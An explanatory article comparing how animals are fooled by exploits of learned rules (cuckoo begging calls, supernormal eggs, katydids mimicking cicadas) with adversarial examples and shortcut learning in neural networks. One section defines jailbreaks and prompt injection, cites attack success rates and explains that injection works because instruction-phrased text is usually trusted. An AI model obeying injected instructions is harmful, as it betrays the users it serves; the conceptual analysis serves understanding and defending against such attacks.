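# Shared learned heuristics and exploits that transfer across AI systems

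## What is an exploit of a learned rule, and what does it mean for it to transfer?

Animals and AI models both respond to detectable signs that usually accompany things they cannot observe directly. A parent bird cannot see how empty its chicks' stomachs are, and a program that sorts photographs receives only pixels. Anything that produces the sign can trigger the same response, even when what the sign usually accompanies is absent. Biologists have studied such deception since the nineteenth century and computer scientists since at least the 2000s, and both have found that a trick that works on one learner often works on others.

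The common cuckoo is a brood parasite, a bird that lays its eggs in the nests of other species and leaves the hosts to raise the young. One regular host is the reed warbler, a much smaller bird. The cuckoo chick gets rid of the warblers' own eggs or nestlings, and the warblers go on feeding it. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, found that reed warblers set their feeding rate by combining the open mouths they see with the calls they hear. A lone cuckoo chick makes a weaker visual display than a whole brood, but it makes up the difference with exaggerated calling and gets as much food as a brood would.

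A *learned heuristic* is a rule that responds to a *cue*, which was usually reliable during learning, instead of to the thing that matters. "Feed more when there is more begging" is one such rule. Its cue is begging, which in most warbler nests comes from the warblers' own hungry young. ("Learned" applies loosely here, since natural selection probably did much of the learning.) An *exploit* is an input that presents the cue without the thing it used to indicate, triggering a response that harms the learner or its user. The cuckoo's call is an exploit, and the warblers lose a brood to it.

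An exploit *transfers* when it succeeds on a learner other than the one it was developed on. That original learner is the *source*, and any learner that meets the exploit later is a *target*. In north-eastern China, for example, cuckoos mostly parasitise the Oriental reed warbler (the source) and only rarely the barn swallow (a target). Transfer can fail, as it did when Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played the calls of warbler-reared cuckoo chicks beside swallow nests and the swallows fed their young less often (*Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*).

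An exploit's success on a new target also counts as transfer only if the exploit hasn't changed. Chicks of the Horsfield's bronze cuckoo hatch with calls like those of their usual host, the superb fairy-wren. The review *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that if someone moves them to the nest of another species, the buff-rumped thornbill, they alter their calls over the following days until these closely match a thornbill chick's. The chick has then developed a new exploit for the new host, so its success there isn't transfer. Likewise, if an attacker keeps adjusting an input while watching how the target responds, the attack's success may not be transfer.

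Two more terms from biology are easy to confuse. A *mimic* is an organism that fools a third party by resembling something else. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) gives the examples of spiders that lure male moths by imitating the female's scent and harmless moths that deter bats by sounding like toxic ones. A *supernormal stimulus* is an artificial or deceptive stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one, which it need not resemble. Kilner and colleagues concluded that the cuckoo chick succeeds by "tuning into the sensory predispositions of its hosts", without copying the begging of a warbler brood.

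### How an AI model comes by its rules

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many rounds of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step between rounds. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*. For example, a small network that tells handwritten 3s from 7s might take in 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and output a score between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as a 7. Training usually starts from random weights. For each batch of pictures, the computer calculates the *gradient*, which gives how much, and in which direction, a small change to each weight would change the error. It then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this process thousands of times. The network learns to tell 3s from 7s without anyone writing down what distinguishes them. Its *representation* of a picture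 is the pattern of numbers inside the network that stands for that picture.

This procedure does not guarantee that a system learns the rule its developers had in mind. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons on pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned position instead of shape. At least three rules, based on shape, position and the number of white pixels, fitted the training pictures equally well, and no test on similar pictures could have shown which one the network had learned.

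The same paper describes classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them. Such a network misses a cow on a beach because there is no grass. A network may also label a lush, empty hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Only the hillside has the structure of an exploit, because it presents the cue without the animal, although nobody designed it as one.

Large language models go through similar stages of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes *pretraining* as the stage in which a model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, producing a *base model* with broad general knowledge. Developers then adapt the base model to a use through further training, called post-training or fine-tuning. A chatbot also learns most of its habit of refusing certain requests at this stage. A *model family* is a set of models from one developer that share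 an architecture (the layout of the network), data or a base model. *Distillation*, which is training one model on the outputs of another, can make models from different families related, and this complicates comparisons between supposedly independent systems.

### Exploits aimed at models

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. With images, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that makes a language model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary and taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, uses the term more broadly and calls the hidden kind "indirect". Success rates for prompt injection fell during 2025, according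 to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* still put them at about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts.

These attacks fit the definition of an exploit to different degrees. Prompt injection fits it fairly well. The cue is text phrased as an instruction. What matters is whether someone with the authority to instruct the model wrote it, and in ordinary use such text mostly does come from someone with that authority. Jailbreaks vary in how well they fit, and for each one somebody would have to show which cue made it work. For adversarial images the cue is often invisible, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that there is still no widely accepted explanation of why they exist. It is therefore a hypothesis that adversarial images exploit a learned heuristic in the sense that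 a cuckoo's call does.

### Training history, and where the match is loose

A learner's *training history* is everything that shaped its responses. For a model this means its data, its starting weights and any later training. For an animal it means ancestry and individual experience. Geirhos and colleagues tell a story about experience: rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, which a rat's eye can barely register, until it emerged that they were smelling the paint. With smell under control, the ability disappeared. (The source is a psychologist's recollection from the early 1990s, so it illustrates the point more than it proves it.)

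Pretraining is only loosely analogous to ancestry, and fine-tuning to experience. Evolution acts on populations by making variants that leave more offspring more common, without improving any single animal's genes. Gradient training instead makes directed corrections to one set of weights. Fine-tuning changes the same weights as pretraining, so it can partly overwrite the results of pretraining, whereas what a warbler learns does not change the genes it passes on.

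Warblers vary within a population, and those that happen to resist the cuckoo leave more young. Every copy of a released model has identical weights, so an exploit that works on one copy will generally work on the rest. A warbler that is fooled raises fewer young of its own, but a model's errors usually harm its user, and a defence appears only if the developer builds one.

A *naive receiver* is an animal whose species has had no contact with the deceiver, so it cannot have evolved or learned a defence. The nearest equivalent is a model whose training included no examples or descriptions of the attack. This is hard to establish for a language model trained on much of the public internet.

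### Three reasons for failing together

When two learners fail on the same input, they may *share a rule* that each learned separately because both encountered the same regularity. For example, two companies might both collect photographs in which cows stand on grass, or two unrelated bird species might both raise chicks that call louder when hungry.

Or they may *share a component or an ancestor*. Two chatbots from different companies can run on the same base model, and two species of warbler can inherit a feeding response from a common ancestor. Both then inherit the same weakness, whatever training or experience each has had since.

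Systems may also fail together because *the input is hard for any learner*. Systems that have nothing in common will fail on a blurred photograph or an ambiguous question, and this can look like a shared flaw. If two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and their errors are independent, they will both fail on about 10 questions. But if all the errors fall among 200 hard questions, and each model gets a hard question wrong half the time at random, both will fail on about 50. That is five times as many, even though the models share no rule or ancestor.

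*Correlated failure* means that several systems fail on the same inputs more often than independent systems would. Whether failures look correlated can depend on the *null model*, the assumption about how often independent systems would agree. In the example, the two models look strongly correlated under a null model that ignores difficulty, but not at all correlated under one that allows for it.

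The explanations make different predictions. If a shared rule is responsible, the weakness should depend on the cue, and training on data in which the cue no longer predicts anything should reduce it, even in unrelated learners. If ancestry is responsible, related learners should share the weakness even when their later experience differs. If the input is simply difficult, people and models of every kind should struggle with it, and their wrong answers should differ unless the input is misleading. More than one explanation can apply to a real case. For example, a species may inherit a rule and also live in surroundings that keep the rule useful, so ancestry and shared experience both predict the same behavior.

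### How far the comparison has gone in print

Researchers have compared animal deception to machine error several times, usually in passing. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) treats the eyespots on a ringlet butterfly's wings as a natural adversarial example that works on many different observers and against many backgrounds. It also describes the mimic octopus, which copies the banding of a sea snake but not its shape, and reports that a standard image classifier labelled a picture of the octopus as a sea snake. This is only one picture, but it fits the finding that such classifiers rely on texture and largely ignore overall shape. In the other direction, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports experiments in which alterations designed to fool networks also swayed people's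 choices between images, even when the participants had unlimited time to look.

The closest comparison comes from Laan and de Polavieja (2018), in *Sensory cheating*. They trained networks to judge the size of a model bird in natural scenes, as a stand-in for animals that size each other up before a fight. They then let the bird's colouring "evolve" to make the bird look bigger to one network. The birds developed sharper edges, darker centres and colours absent from the training pictures. Patterns developed against one network usually fooled four others, though each started from different weights and saw the pictures in a different order. They also fooled a network with a different non-linear step, but not one trained for only 100 rounds instead of the usual 7,000.

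The networks started from different weights, so they did not inherit a shared flaw and must have learned it separately. But they all trained on the same images and had similar architectures, and the experiment does not show which of these mattered more. The barely trained network is also weak evidence about difficulty, because a network that cannot yet judge size has no rule to exploit. Laan and de Polavieja intended their networks to represent different brains within a species, but they tested no live animals. Their suggestion that the bright colours of male guppies work partly as adversarial examples is a conjecture.

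Rademaker, Bengio and François (2019), in *Attack and Defense in Cellular Decision-Making*, took the mathematics further, using immune cells instead of animals. A T cell has to react to a few foreign molecules, which stay bound to its receptors for a long time, and ignore the body's own, which soon fall off. Molecules called antagonists can block the reaction. In the simplest version of the model, the cell's response is an average binding time, T = Σkτ / Σk, where k is the rate at which a molecule binds and τ is how long it stays. Suppose there are 100 foreign molecules with k = 1, and 10,000 others are added whose k and τ are both only 0.01. Together, the added molecules double the bottom of the fraction and add almost nothing to the top, so the response falls by about half and may drop below the threshold for action, though each one alone has a negligible effect. An adversarial image works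 on a simple digit classifier in the same way, through faint changes to many background pixels that add up to a large change in the score. Rademaker and colleagues showed that a standard method for computing such images, when applied to the cell model, also produces a large number of weakly binding molecules. They then adapted a defence from the cell, which steeply discounts weak binding. Darkening faint pixels before the image reached the network removed most of the effect, but stronger changes to a few well-chosen pixels remained a separate problem. The comparison covers one decision-maker at a time, and on transfer they remark only that adversarial examples often carry over between algorithms.

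## Why can a fake draw a stronger response than the real thing, and why does the rule survive?

A common cuckoo chick grows to six times the weight of the birds that feed it, and its mouth is much brighter and redder than those of their own young. Yet hosts that throw badly matched cuckoo eggs out of the nest never reject the chick, as Davies (1999) points out in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*. The two puzzles are why an animal responds strongly to something that barely resembles its own young, and why natural selection has not removed the response.

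### Gull chicks, tern chicks and giant eggs

The best-known work on strong responses to fakes comes from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen. An adult herring gull has a yellow beak with a red patch on the lower half. When chicks peck at the patch, the parent brings up food. In 1947 Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard gull heads with patches of different colours and counted the pecks. According to the textbooks, the chicks preferred red without having to learn it.

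In the original data, which Tinbergen published in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He later blamed his method, because he had shown the red patch far more often than the others and the chicks had got used to it. He ran another experiment in which red and black appeared equally often, found that the chicks pecked more at red, and used the result to correct the earlier numbers. John Whitfield told the story on *Nature*'s website in 2009, in an article that Talpa's *The red spot* quotes at length. Tinbergen was open about the correction at first, but he left it out of his books of 1951 and 1953.

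When Tinbergen moved from Leiden to Oxford, he left his data sheets and cardboard models behind. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate found the discrepancies and that students on his course suggested redoing the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues reported repeating it twice with replicas of the models. When they showed red more often than the other colours, as Tinbergen had, red was not the favourite. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the other colours kept the same order. The extra showings had disproportionately reduced the chicks' interest in red, as Tinbergen had guessed. He was therefore right about the chicks, but for sixty years the evidence was weaker than his readers had reason to think.

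The colour experiment is a poor example of a supernormal stimulus, though it is often used as one, because the natural colour drew the most pecks. Tinbergen and Perdeck published better evidence from gull chicks in 1950. A thin red rod with white bands near the tip drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* describes a similar case. Arctic terns have plain red beaks in the breeding season and black-tipped ones in winter. The chicks pecked more at the black-tipped beak, even though a parent feeding chicks would normally have a plain red one. Adding a contrasting spot to a model beak also increased pecking.

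The effect is easier to see with eggs. Tinbergen's famous example was an oystercatcher trying to sit on an artificial egg far larger than its own. His pupil Gerard Baerends tested the effect much more thoroughly. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes how he decorated about two hundred dummy eggs, including square, glass and giant ones, and swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. Gulls retrieve eggs that lie outside the nest. The gulls in the colony ignored flat eggs and disliked square ones, but went to great lengths to recover a big egg with rounded corners.

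The accounts of this work agree on size but disagree about the markings. The Groningen page reports that the gulls cared little about dots, whereas Davies describes the supernormal egg as slightly larger than the gull's own and more finely speckled. Davies adds that cuckoo eggs tend to be larger and more finely speckled than their hosts' eggs. That would make sense if cuckoos were exploiting the same preference, but herring gulls are not cuckoo hosts, and the resemblance doesn't show that reed warblers share the gulls' preference.

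### Peak shift

Ordinary learning can produce a preference for something the learner has never met. If a pigeon gets food for pecking at a light of a certain colour, it will also peck at similar colours, but less as they get further from the original. If pecking at a second, nearby colour never brings food, the pigeon learns to hold back from that colour and, to a lesser extent, from its neighbours. This reduces pecking at the rewarded colour more than at colours further from the unrewarded one, so the pigeon pecks most at a colour slightly beyond the one that brought food.

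This is *peak shift*, the tendency of a trained preference to be strongest for a stimulus beyond the rewarded one, in the direction away from the unrewarded one. Livesey and McLaren (2009) trace the explanation to Spence's 1937 analysis of overlapping gradients.

To see it in numbers, put the rewarded stimulus at x = 0 and the unrewarded one at x = −1. The scale could be colour, size or anything else that varies smoothly. Let both kinds of learning spread out in a bell curve, and let the holding back be half as strong as the attraction. The response is then

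r(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5 exp(−(x+1)²/2)

At the rewarded stimulus this gives 1 − 0.30, or about 0.70. The slope of the curve is

r′(x) = −x exp(−x²/2) + 0.5 (x+1) exp(−(x+1)²/2)

At x = 0 the first term is zero, because a bell curve is flat at its top, and the second term is about 0.30. The response is therefore still rising at the stimulus that brought food, so its peak must be at a larger x.

| Stimulus (x) | Response r(x) |
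|---|---|
| −1 (no reward) | 0.11 |
| 0 (reward) | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.13 |

Every stimulus between 0 and about 0.6 draws a stronger response than the rewarded one, though the animal has never seen any of them. The effect depends on the animal having had to tell two similar stimuli apart. If the unrewarded stimulus were at x = −3 instead, the peak would move by less than 0.02.

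The table also shows that the response has nearly gone by x = 2, so exaggeration works on this kind of learner only up to a point. Real animals often behave this way. Livesey and McLaren note that many laboratory animals show little or no preference for stimuli physically very different from the rewarded one.

Peak shift therefore explains a modest exaggeration better than it explains a gull struggling to retrieve a giant egg. The gull behaves more as though its response kept rising with size. One possible reason is that real eggs vary only a little. "Prefer the bigger egg" and "prefer the bigger egg, up to a point" would have led to the same choices for nearly every egg gulls laid, so little would have favoured the more careful rule. Similarly, more than one rule fit the stars-and-moons network's training pictures.

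### Chickens, students and faces

If peak shift comes from learning to tell two things apart, very different animals that learn the same distinction should show it in the same direction. *Chickens prefer beautiful humans* (Ghirlanda, Jansson and Enquist, 2002) reports an experiment that bears on this, though it had another purpose.

Ghirlanda and colleagues averaged photographs of human faces to make one typical male face and one typical female face. They trained some chickens to peck at the female face and not the male one, and others to do the reverse. They then made a series of seven faces running from male to female. The middle three were the two averages with a blend between them. A computer extended the differences between the averages to produce two exaggeratedly male faces at one end and two exaggeratedly female faces at the other. The chickens pecked most at the exaggerated versions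 of whichever face had brought them food. University students, asked how much they would like to go on a date with each person, favoured the same exaggerated faces of the opposite sex. The researchers concluded that such human preferences come from general properties of nervous systems and not from a special adaptation for faces.

The experiment used only six chickens and 14 students. The blog post *Chickens Prefer Extrapolated Examples* (2013) also offers a simpler explanation. Training a bird to prefer A to B also teaches it to prefer whatever lies further from B in the direction of A. The post suggests the same would happen with most pairs of categories, so the agreement between chickens and students is weak evidence about how far human taste in faces is innate. It proposes a better test, which is to train the birds on one set of real faces and then compare their pecking with people's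 ratings on a separate set.

The objection is a good one against the paper's claim about beauty, and it also makes the experiment relevant to transfer. If it holds, chickens and students could favour the same exaggerated faces because they had learned the same distinction, without sharing any instinct about faces. The case does not quite meet the definition of transfer, since a computer made the faces without reference to either learner and the faces harmed nobody. But one set of altered inputs did push two very different learners the same way. The weak point is that the experimenters taught the chickens to tell the faces apart but could only assume that the students had learned to do so in everyday life. Training other chickens on a distinction that people don't make, and checking whether the agreement disappears, would test the objection directly.

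### Simulated females and their critics

Enquist had already explored the idea with Anthony Arak, using simulated animals. India Environment Portal's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* describes their 1993 model. The input to a small neural network represented a male bird with a tail of a certain length, and the strength of the output represented the female's response. Enquist and Arak adjusted the networks with a procedure that imitated natural selection. They argued that any system that learns to recognise something will also have "hidden preferences" for things it has never met, and that males can evolve to exploit these. This could explain extravagant ornaments without assuming that females have what Darwin called an aesthetic sense.

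A year later, Enquist and Arak extended the argument to symmetry. Their new networks had an artificial retina of seven by seven cells, each with receptors for red, green and blue, which gave each of the 15 model neurons 147 inputs. They concluded that a system that must recognise an object from many angles will come to favour symmetrical patterns.

In *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (1995), Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford argued that networks this simple may not behave like the recognition systems of real animals in the ways that matter. They showed that the networks' responses to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal responses, and suggested that the preference for symmetry may have come from the way Enquist and Arak set the model up. Later modelling, which relaxed some of the assumptions, supports the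 suggestion about symmetry, since the apparent preference for complex symmetry turned out to be a preference for uniform patterns.

Dawkins and Guilford did not object to neural networks in general, and thought more sophisticated ones captured known properties of vision. Later researchers have moved in that direction, for instance by giving networks different histories of frog calls, or by using natural scenes, as Laan and de Polavieja did. The 1993 model shows that hidden preferences can arise in a simple recogniser, but it can't show that a particular bird has them.

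### Rare enemies

Hosts may not have evolved a better rule because they face weaker selection pressure than cuckoos do. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, suggested that the two sides of such a contest may face unequal pressure. They called this the "life–dinner principle" because in a chase the prey runs for its life and the predator only for a meal. Similarly, a cuckoo chick that isn't fed dies, while a pair of warblers that raises one loses a brood but may breed again.

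A common species is also unlikely to evolve much in response to an enemy that few of its members ever meet, which is called the *rare-enemy effect*. Every living cuckoo had ancestors that fooled a host, but most warblers' parents never encountered a cuckoo.

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both ideas into equations. In their simpler model, the strength of selection on prey to escape is

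S = aN_y / (μN_x + apN_y)

N_x and N_y are the numbers of prey and predators, a is how often each predator attacks, p is the share of attacks that succeed, and μ is the rate at which prey die from other causes. When a and μ are 1 and p is 0.5, S is about 0.67 with one predator per prey animal and about 0.01 with one predator per hundred prey.

But rarity has this effect only because the prey also die from other causes. If μ is zero, S equals 1/p however rare the predator is, because escaping it is then the only way to live longer. McLean and colleagues modelled predators, not brood parasites, so their figures don't apply to cuckoos, but their reasoning probably does, since warblers also lose nests to predators and bad weather.

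### The cost of rejecting

A host can also reject one of its own eggs by mistake. Suppose a host loses four chicks if it accepts a parasite and one if it rejects its own egg. If the chance of parasitism is q, rejecting a suspicious egg saves four chicks with probability q and loses one with probability 1 − q. On average, rejection saves more chicks than it loses when 4q is greater than 1 − q, which means when q is above 20%. Below that, a host does better to accept the egg, even though a cuckoo will sometimes fool it.

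Davies gives a more realistic calculation for reed warblers facing a cuckoo egg that closely matches their own. A normal nest holds four warbler eggs, and a parasitised nest holds three because the cuckoo removes one before laying. Warblers that try to reject the cuckoo's egg pick the wrong egg 30% of the time. When they pick the right one, they still break an average of half an egg of their own.

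| | Cuckoo egg in the nest | No cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 4 |
| Reject | 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 3.64 |

Davies puts the threshold at 19%, after rounding 3.64 to 3.6. Without the rounding, it is about 17%. Cuckoos parasitise about 6% of reed warbler nests across Britain, well below either figure. The warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs.

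Warblers also change their behaviour with the risk. When Davies and Brooke put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection of the well-matched eggs rose to 56%. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, parasitism fell from 22% of nests in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in the mid-1990s, while rejection of badly matched eggs fell from 75% to 25%. The drop in rejection was probably too fast for genetic change, so individual birds must be adjusting. A host may therefore sometimes accept a cuckoo egg even when it has reason to be suspicious, because it does better by leaving the egg alone.

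### Why hosts check eggs but not chicks

Many cuckoo hosts learn what their own eggs look like and reject eggs that differ. It seems strange that they don't also learn to reject cuckoo chicks, which differ far more from their own. Lotem (1993), in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, offered an explanation based on what a bird sees the first time it breeds.

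A first-time breeder with a cuckoo egg in its nest also sees its own eggs. It may learn to accept both kinds, which leaves it unprotected against cuckoos later but does not make it reject its own eggs. The mistake is much worse with chicks, because the young cuckoo has thrown everything else out of the nest. A bird that learned from this first brood would learn that its chicks look like cuckoos and would reject its own young in every later year.

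In a simplified model where the risk of parasitism is the same each time, a bird that learns to recognize its chicks from its first brood does worse than one that accepts every chick. The learner gains when its own chicks come first and a cuckoo comes later, because it can then reject the cuckoo. It loses when the cuckoo comes first and its own chicks come later, because it then rejects its own chicks. These two orders are equally likely, so learning is better only if rejecting a cuckoo chick saves more than a whole brood is worth. It can't save that much, because the cuckoo has already destroyed the brood. The host saves only the effort of several weeks' feeding and perhaps enough time for another attempt.

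Lotem's model also predicts that hosts will recognise chicks more often when the parasite grows up beside their own young, since a first-time breeder then sees both. Biologists mostly find this. Davies notes that parasitic chicks are also more likely to resemble the hosts' young in such nests, as with African *Vidua* finches, whose nestlings match the mouth patterns of the chicks they grow up with.

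The argument rules out one way of learning, but hosts may still reject chicks. Superb fairy-wrens abandon some nests that contain only a bronze-cuckoo chick, although that chick also gets rid of its nestmates. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* (2026) still describes the chick stage as a gap in research on brood parasites.

### Lag or equilibrium

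Biologists have two general explanations for why hosts accept a parasite. The *evolutionary lag* explanation is that hosts would do better to reject it but haven't yet had time to evolve the defence. The *equilibrium* explanation is that acceptance is the best they can do given the drawbacks of defending themselves, so it should last.

The strongest evidence for lag comes from the brown-headed cowbird, a North American brood parasite that spread over the past two hundred years as people cleared forests. Davies describes work by Hosoi and Rothstein comparing its old hosts, which live in grassland and scrub, with forest species it reached only recently. The old hosts reject more eggs, and the old hosts that lose most to cowbirds reject the most, whereas the new hosts show no such pattern. Lag could also explain why 27 of 51 cowbird hosts hardly ever reject a foreign egg, compared with 15 of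 58 cuckoo hosts.

Young birds accept odd eggs more often than older ones do, as we would expect if some of them learned the wrong eggs in their first year. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992) proposed in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age* that partial rejection might therefore be a stable outcome. A model by Takasu and colleagues produces a similar result for a different reason. As rejection spreads, cuckoos become rarer, until the risk is too low for rejection to benefit the hosts. The population can then settle into a mixture of rejecters and accepters.

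It is sometimes unclear whether hosts accept a fake because they have not yet evolved a defence or because rejecting eggs risks harmful mistakes. The dunnock, a small brown bird that lays plain blue eggs, accepts the cuckoo's pale, spotted ones, although in Britain it is parasitised about as often as hosts that reject them. Davies expects nature to contain both kinds of case, which seems the safest reading. An exploit that depends on evolutionary lag should fade as the hosts evolve, while one that depends on the risk of mistakes could work indefinitely.

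### How far a parasite can exaggerate

*Parasites and supernormal manipulation* (Holen et al., 2001) uses game theory to show why a parasite can't exaggerate its signal without limit, even if stronger signals bring more food. Once a signal is strong enough, it identifies the sender as a parasite, and hosts that reject unusually intense signals start to do better than hosts that accept everything. The parasite has to stay below a threshold, which depends on how common parasites are. Supernormal signals are stable only when parasitism is rare enough.

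The 20% rule from earlier gives a rough idea of how this works. Suppose that 6% of nests contain a cuckoo and that every cuckoo calls at a certain intensity. If half of normal broods also call that intensely, only about 11% of the nests with such calls hold a cuckoo, so rejection isn't worthwhile. If only a tenth of normal broods do, the figure rises to about 39%, and rejection becomes worthwhile. The threshold is about a quarter of normal broods. If only 2% of nests held cuckoos, the threshold would fall to about 8%, so a rarer parasite could use a more unusual call without making rejection worthwhile.

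The cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest seems to stay within such a limit. Davies, Kilner and Noble put single blackbird and song thrush chicks, which weigh as much as a young cuckoo, into warbler nests, and the warblers fed them less than they would a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker played cuckoo begging calls, the warblers fed these chicks as much as a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole brood of warblers had the same effect. The call is extreme for one chick but ordinary for a full nest, so a warbler that rejected everything that sounded like it would also abandon its own broods.

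## Does a trick work on species that never met the trickster?

Reed warblers and cuckoos have a long shared history, so a cuckoo chick's call may succeed in a warbler's nest either because it evolved to suit that one host or because it exploits a rule that many birds follow. Playing the call to a species that has never met cuckoos helps to separate these explanations, since neither species has had a chance to adapt to the other. Biologists have done this with a few birds. They have also done roughly the reverse with a deceptive insect, by playing it the songs of victims it had never met.

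### A katydid that answers cicadas

The spotted predatory katydid is a relative of the crickets that lives in the dry interior of Australia. In 2005, the biologists David Marshall and Kathy Hill heard what sounded like loud female cicadas answering a male near Cunnamulla, Queensland, but the replies came from katydids. *Versatile Aggressive Mimicry of Cicadas by an Australian Predatory Katydid* (Marshall and Hill, 2009) describes how the katydid imitates a female cicada's reply, waits for the male to approach, and eats him.

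In this group of cicadas the male sings and a receptive female answers by flicking her wings, which makes a click about a thousandth of a second long. The male recognises the click by its timing, because nothing in the sound identifies her species. His song contains a burst of sound, the cue, and in the few species Marshall and Hill had measured, the female's click came 29 to 68 milliseconds after it. Katydids answering one wild male cicada made all 108 of their clicks after a cue, with an average delay of 58 milliseconds.

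The male's rule is roughly "a click just after my cue is a female". The rule can be loose because the female answers only her own species' song, which she probably recognises by parts other than the cue. In most of these species the cue is a fairly short burst that stops abruptly, so a katydid that clicks after such bursts will sound like the right female to many kinds of male, even if it can't recognise their songs.

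Marshall and Hill collected 14 katydids, kept them near caged cicadas, and played them recorded cicada songs through a laptop. The katydids placed their clicks correctly more than half the time for 22 of the 26 cicada species tested, and at least 90% of the time for 18. Eleven of the 26 species live in New Zealand or the United States, where the katydid does not occur, and it reached 90% on nine of those. Some of these scores come from very few clicks, and the score for the one American species comes from only three.

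The scores also depend on the song. If nearly every burst is a cue, a katydid that clicked after bursts at random would do well too. For ten species, Marshall and Hill could count the bursts that were cues and those that were not. Six of them show how much this matters:

| Cicada | Home | Bursts that were cues | Clicks placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kikihia subalpina* | New Zealand | 50% | 100% (11 of 11) |
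| *Kikihia* "nelsonensis" | New Zealand | 51% | 90% (18 of 20) |
| *Maoricicada campbelli* | New Zealand | 50% | 79% (34 of 43) |
| *Kikihia* "aotea" | New Zealand | 91% | 99% (150 of 152) |
| *Pauropsalta melanopygia* | Australia | 92% | 95% (19 of 20) |
| "Swinging tigris" | Australia | 28% | 47% (32 of 68) |

The 95% for *Pauropsalta melanopygia* is not evidence of skill, but the 47% for "swinging tigris" (a field nickname for a species without a formal name) is well above chance. The katydids beat chance convincingly on nine of the ten species. They failed on *Kikihia scutellaris*, another New Zealand cicada, placing only one click in 25 correctly.

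Other observations suggest that the katydid's own rule is crude. After loud, high-pitched noise, the katydids clicked back at almost any sharp sound, including coins and keyboard taps. Some answered only the cues at first, then also answered other parts of the song as they became more excited.

For the foreign species, Marshall and Hill tested only the katydid's replies. No New Zealand or American males were present, so nobody knows whether the replies would have attracted them. All the captures were of Australian cicadas in a camping tent. Katydids lured males of three species there, and males of three more species, kept in separate cages, responded to the clicks. In the wild, Marshall and Hill saw one male approach a katydid, but he flew off before it could catch him.

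Marshall and Hill found that they could attract male cicadas of many species by snapping their fingers within about a tenth of a second of the right burst in the male's song. They used such sounds to work out where the female's reply belongs in the songs of hundreds of species. This is the best evidence that the katydid's trick would work on foreign males, because cicadas have no evolutionary history with people snapping their fingers, so these males were naive receivers. However, a person has to find the right burst for each species, while the katydid does this without help.

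Male cicadas that live with the katydid may be harder to fool. *Kobonga oxleyi*, the species that katydids were answering near Cunnamulla, has a plain rhythm that should be easy to follow, yet its males become wary after one badly timed snap. Marshall and Hill suggest that katydids have eaten the less careful males. They also suggest that some Australian cicadas have evolved false cues, which make a katydid click too early but don't prompt a female to reply. They tested neither idea.

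### Begging calls played to strangers

The shiny cowbird is a South American brood parasite with many hosts. House wrens often raise its chicks, whose trembling call of repeated syllables sounds nothing like the short "chip" of a wren chick. In *Host manipulation via begging call structure in the brood-parasitic shiny cowbird*, Gloag and Kacelnik (2013) played both calls, matched for loudness and calls per minute, at wren nests that held no cowbird. The wrens brought more food during the cowbird calls.

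Further playbacks explained why. Each syllable of the cowbird's call had about the same effect as one whole wren call, so a six-syllable call, for example, would draw about the same response as six wren calls. Gloag and Kacelnik then repeated the experiments with great tits, a species with no history of parasitism, and the tits responded much as the wrens had. They concluded that the cowbird exploits a feeding rule common among birds.

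This is better evidence of transfer than the katydid study, because the receivers were naive and the exploit did not change. But it covers only one naive species, and Gloag and Kacelnik expect the call to work mainly on birds whose own chicks have simple calls.

A parasitic chick that gets host parents to make more trips may not get the extra food. Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) found that hungry cowbird chicks brought host parents back to the nest as effectively as the hosts' own chicks did. But shiny cowbirds in thrush nests were less successful at getting the food once it arrived.

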